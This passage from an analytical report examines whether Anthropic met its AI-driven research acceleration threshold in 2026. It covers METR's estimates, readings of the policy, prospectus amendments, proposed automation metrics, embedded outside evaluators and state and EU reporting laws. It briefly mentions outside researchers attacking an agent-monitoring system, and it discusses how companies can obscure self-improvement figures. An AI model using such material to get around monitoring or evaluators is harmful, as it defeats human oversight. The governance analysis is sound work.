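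The autumn system cards, which thezvi cites, are hard to compare with the August report. They put the acceleration at 1.5 or more (Opus 5.5, 22 September) and later at about 1.7 (Haiku 5.5). A true value of 1.8 would fit both "less than 2" and "at least 1.5", so they don't show whether Anthropic was speeding up. The 1.7 is lower than the 1.97 METR calculated for July, which suggests Anthropic measured the pace differently in the two documents or revised its estimate downwards.

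### Whether the relevant figure is 1.9 or 1.6

In its eleven-week assessment, METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's index had sped up by a factor of 1.9 and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. On those figures, the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

Both 1.9 and 1.6 are below 2, but 1.9 is within the margin of error and 1.6 is far below. Which one applies depends on what the policy means by "the rate we'd expect" without AI.

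On a strict reading, it means the pace Anthropic would have today if it took AI away and kept everything else, including its new staff and any recent breakthroughs. Anthropic would therefore have to double 1.18 and reach 2.36 times the old pace. If AI still accounted for only 80% of the increase as progress sped up, the requirement would rise further, because the other causes would be growing too. With s as AI's share, the overall acceleration needed is

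$$a = \frac{2s}{2s - 1}$$

| AI's share of the increase | Acceleration needed on the strict reading |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 80% | 2.7 |
| 60% | 6 |
| 50% or less | No acceleration is enough |

On a looser reading, the expected rate is what Anthropic would have forecast from its earlier progress. Anthropic then compares 1.9 with 2 and separately considers whether AI is a plausible cause.

The looser reading fits the policy as a whole better. The second condition lists extra staff and computing power as alternative explanations and requires only that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. On the strict reading, the first condition would already have excluded those explanations, making the second largely redundant. "Substantial" would also be an odd word for AI's required contribution if a contribution of half could never qualify.

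The strict reading still has some support. Taken alone, the first condition describes a world without AI help, and Benzinga's account suggests that Anthropic used such a world as its comparison in August. If Anthropic used the strict reading in August and the looser one in November, that difference alone could explain much of the change in its answer.

METR's figures easily satisfy the second condition, since 80% is a substantial share. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had started the speed-up in 2025, but it also considered AI "a key factor" in keeping it going. The condition is about what explains the doubling, so AI could meet it by sustaining a speed-up that something else started.

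The historical baseline is harder to determine. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year with its average between March 2024 and October 2025, which was about 15 points a year. But the policy's baseline is the fastest extended pace without significant AI help. If Anthropic once gained 20 points a year over three model generations, the recent pace would be only 1.45 times as fast.

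The acceleration estimate of 1.9 could also be too low, because METR's baseline period includes eight months in which Anthropic's staff already had Claude Code. If AI was already adding 10% to the pace then, the baseline without AI would be lower and the acceleration would be 2.1.

In a post that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra read METR's report alongside the policy and thought that the threshold "has already been crossed". Her reading is reasonable, but it depends on a baseline that Anthropic has not published.

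### The prospectus and the Mythos 5.2 card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the same time, and it revised its prospectus twice in 15 days. Zinner compares the three versions and quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released the day before the third version.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Threshold not met, acceleration below 2 |
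| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Threshold met |

METR's report came out on 5 November, between the two amendments. Anthropic wrote in the second amendment that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that it had not relied on its observations of current models.

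The system card and the amendment can both be right, although they appear to conflict. The first way to meet the threshold is for a model to replace Anthropic's research staff, and in the card Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing that. The second way concerns the rate of progress, which is measured across a series of models rather than from one. The policy also counts an expected doubling, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait for its released models to show one.

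Counting expected progress makes sense for a safety rule because benchmark scores lag behind the research. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". If it waited for three generations of models to confirm a doubling, the precautions would come too late for all three.

But outsiders have much less to check when a determination is about the future. The filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic's redactions kept out of its report.

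The second amendment also omits Anthropic's earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The omission doesn't show that a current model had crossed it, since the Mythos 5.2 card said a day earlier that the newest released model had not. Anthropic may have cut the statement because it would have confused readers next to the new determination.

External review is required when a risk report covers a *model* that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic declares the threshold met only because of what it expects from future models, it could argue that the requirement does not apply yet, even though the point of counting expectations is partly to act early. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

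### What a securities filing adds

A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as the opinion blog Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. This makes the filing better evidence than a post on X or a launch video, where an error has little consequence for the company.

Investors could sue if Anthropic had never made the determination, or had made it without believing it. They would find it much harder to win a case over an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect a doubling, but it does little to show that they are right.

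Legal risk also affects how a company words its warnings. If Anthropic warns that it "may" miss an acceleration when it knows it has already missed one, investors could call the warning misleading. That would explain the change on 2 November, and it makes the admission fairly convincing, because few companies would invent such a failure just before selling shares. But a company has more to fear from leaving out a risk than from mentioning one that never happens, so Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to declare the threshold met early, while the evidence was still uncertain.

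The commercial incentives are also mixed. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, nine days after the second amendment. Investors may have welcomed a sign of faster progress, but meeting the threshold also commits the company to expensive security work and closer outside scrutiny. A company that cared only about its share price might have preferred to report a pace of 1.9, below the threshold.

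On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. The prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so Tech Trenches, a blog otherwise scornful of the announcement, accepts that Anthropic did move something. But nobody outside the company saw the original date or can confirm when training starts.

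Shares rose about 7% on the morning of that announcement. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### The report Anthropic promised

In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against the policy, "in the coming weeks". Four days later, the company again promised to publish more soon, this time in the Mythos 5.2 card. Zinner reported on 12 November finding no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report. Anyone who read only those pages would have thought the threshold was still unmet.

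The policy sets a firmer deadline than McCandlish did. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and discuss in each one whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, so the next report is due by mid-February 2027. Readers could check the November determination only if Anthropic stated the two baseline rates and the pace it expects from its future models.

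## Proposed metrics, outside audits and legal reporting duties

Anthropic alone decides whether to publish the baselines behind its November determination. Standard metrics, outside evaluators and legal duties could each give companies less control over such decisions.

### What companies could measure

The fullest list of metrics comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They propose 14, which cover how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and human oversight. Companies would have to collect most of them. These five bear most directly on self-improvement claims:

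| Metric | Who could collect it | Sign of more automation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share: computing costs as a share of all research spending | The company's accountants | The share rises | A larger training run also raises it |
| Researchers' use of time | The company, with tracking software | People spend less time on research tasks and more on directing and checking AI | Software can't record thinking away from the screen |
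| Use of computing power | The company, or outsiders roughly from spending | Internal agents take a larger share | Companies may sort the same work differently |
| Number of researchers | The company, or outsiders from sites such as LinkedIn | The number falls | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| Compute efficiency | The company | The computing power needed for a given score falls faster | Human ideas and better data have the same effect |

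If a lab spends $8 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on researchers, its capital share is 80%. An extra $10 billion training run would raise the share to 90%, even if AI did no more of the work. A company that wanted to report a lower share could book part of the run as a product cost. Chan and colleagues suggest that standard tax definitions of research spending could help compare companies, and these definitions would also leave less room to reclassify costs in this way.

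The record of researchers' time could help settle the dispute about Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If every project needs a fixed amount of coding and of other work, the researcher who spent 40% of her time on code before AI made her coding eight times as fast now spends 8% of her time on it (0.05 ÷ 0.65). If extra code can partly replace other work, as the Cobb-Douglas function assumes, she does best by still spending 40% of her time on code and producing far more of it. An auditor with the time records could see which assumption fits better. But the company could make the records harder to interpret by counting an hour spent checking Claude's code as "writing and debugging".

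A useful metric is the ratio of computing power used by agents working for the company's staff to that used by models serving its customers. If both uses triple, the company may just have grown. If internal use triples while customer use rises by half, the ratio doubles, and automation is a more likely cause. The ratio can still change for other reasons, such as weak sales.

Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring research progress itself, but a company could truthfully report different results depending on the scale at which it tests. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of two model designs in which the newer one was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs about 30 times larger.

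Headcount is probably the weakest of the five metrics. People can become more valuable while AI does most of the work around them, so a lab may keep hiring until shortly before it no longer needs human staff. Chan and colleagues point out a similar problem with the whole list. If AI does every task except setting the direction of research, automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

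Outsiders cannot easily verify numbers that a company collects about itself. Chan and colleagues expect that some companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention, and suggest paying outside organisations to collect the data by a standard method.

Toner and colleagues also list indicators and mark which ones look easy to collect and which look most valuable. They give both marks to two indicators from inside companies, measurements of research progress and researchers' own impressions. They also mark the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one as easy to collect, which makes sense because the company knows both dates.

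### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has published far more than OpenAI about how it is keeping the promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

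Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
3. They have employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. If an evaluator at the first level publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is still working or Anthropic has withheld approval.

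OpenAI's comparable record is more limited. METR's *Updates*, a dated list that runs to 5 November, includes one project inside OpenAI that autumn. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its agents. METR had published a similar three-week test at Anthropic in March. The list shows no embedded METR team at OpenAI, although OpenAI may have made arrangements with other organizations.

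Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compared them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. His objection is stronger for ruling out rare incidents than for measuring common things, such as how staff use AI. A random sample of a few hundred internal records is enough to estimate how much of the work AI leads. But if one record in 1,000 contains evidence of a serious incident, a team that reads 500 at random has a 61% chance of missing every such record.

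Larger teams will be hard to build. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports.

The company also still chooses its evaluator, which experts quoted by CNA see as a threat to independence. METR depends on donations rather than fees, and its published policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Even so, a company can still choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

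### METR's terms on redaction and disclosure

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR had more editorial independence than in its earlier evaluations. METR notified the companies by sending them its draft but did not ask for their approval. In exchange, a company could leave the pilot without METR disclosing that it had left. This makes companies more willing to join but weakens the published results as evidence about the industry, because the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to leave.

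In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR tried to mark each conclusion that rested on non-public evidence, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private. Under the October terms, METR can challenge redactions without revealing what they cover, and Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices.

On 14 October METR proposed conditions for outside reviews at every developer. Developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and readers would learn what the evaluators could not see and what the company had removed. Private interviews would be especially useful for checking claims about uplift, because an employee who thinks a fourfold estimate is wrong may not want to say so in front of a manager. Readers would know that information was missing, but they still would not have it, as METR's eleven-week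 assessment at Anthropic showed.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

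The public can't read those summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests. The law requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model only when they make the model available to others. It therefore doesn't require one for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company keeps for its own staff.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition doesn't include faster research, so a company could double its pace of research and comply without reporting the doubling itself. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but "less than a factor of 2" was a true description of an estimate of 1.97.

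New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian model and adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it couldn't have produced any reports in 2026. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits, but only from 2028. These audits would help to verify self-improvement claims if the auditors examined internal models and the developer's measurements of its own pace. An audit that only checked whether the developer had followed its published framework would provide little evidence about either.

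The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market. Its recitals, which explain how to read the law, exclude a model that its provider uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Toner and colleagues add that the act may not cover internal use outside the EU. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers of the most capable models on the market send a detailed risk report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

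Toner and colleagues concluded in January that California's SB 53 and the EU code "do little to create transparency" about automated research. They see more promise in SB 53's whistleblower protections. Earlier protections mostly covered reports of illegal conduct, and it is legal for a company to let AI run its research.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which could mean a six-person team working on site or a consultant with a narrow brief. Nobody can enforce the pledge if a signatory uses neither.

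### Trade secrets and a roadmap for rivals

Companies object that the most useful evidence is also the most valuable to competitors. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic had become more open in the negotiations by 15 October, according to an unnamed source cited by CNA. McCandlish's argument that disclosure could show others how to go faster is about safety as well as profit.

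The objection is much stronger for some metrics than for others. Chan and colleagues rate detailed figures on computing power as highly sensitive, because they reveal a company's resources and how productively it uses them. They rate capital share as moderately sensitive and staff surveys as low in sensitivity.

Toner and colleagues suggest giving governments the details and the public a general account. Chan and colleagues suggest publishing only industry averages. Averages protect secrets, but they can hide the company that matters most. If one lab has doubled its pace and four others have sped up by a factor of 1.2, the average is 1.36, and readers can't tell from it that any lab reached 2.

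Companies also worry about leaks from the evaluators. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how its staff refer to unreleased models only by code names and keep a separate copy of the software for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. The worry is still reasonable, because METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

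People with government experience raised a different objection at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe. AI companies already share a good deal with officials informally, and strict legal duties could put lawyers in charge of what they share. A law could also fix a list of indicators that soon goes out of date. These are good reasons to keep mandatory reporting short, but they don't show that voluntary reporting is enough, because most readers of company announcements can't ask officials what the companies told them.

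### Which duties would have made a difference in 2026

A few narrow duties to publish would have changed what outsiders knew during the year.

| Duty | Case | What outsiders would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| State the measured acceleration, its baseline and its margin of error | Anthropic's August risk report | The estimate was about 1.97, almost three months before METR published that figure |
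| Publish the date on which staff start using a new model for research | GPT-6 Astra | The date that Willison had to guess from a chart of AI spending |
| Report within days when a training pause ends | OpenAI's September pause | Training resumed on 1 October, three weeks before OpenAI announced it |
| Report how often agents succeed without help, by length of task | OpenAI's research intern | The unaided success rates in September, when OpenAI claimed the intern, instead of in November |

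None of the laws above imposes any of these duties. California officials may have learned more about internal models from SB 53's confidential summaries, but forecasters, investors and other researchers learned nothing from them.

The first duty would have mattered most, because it would have shown in August how close Anthropic was to its threshold. It would also have been a small burden, since the company already had the measurements and publishing the number would not have revealed any technique. The second and third duties would mainly have helped people who forecast release dates.

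No reporting duty would have established how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, because nobody has that measurement. A law could require the company to show its evidence to an evaluator and let the evaluator publish a range for the figure. That would at least give the public a second estimate to compare with METR's.
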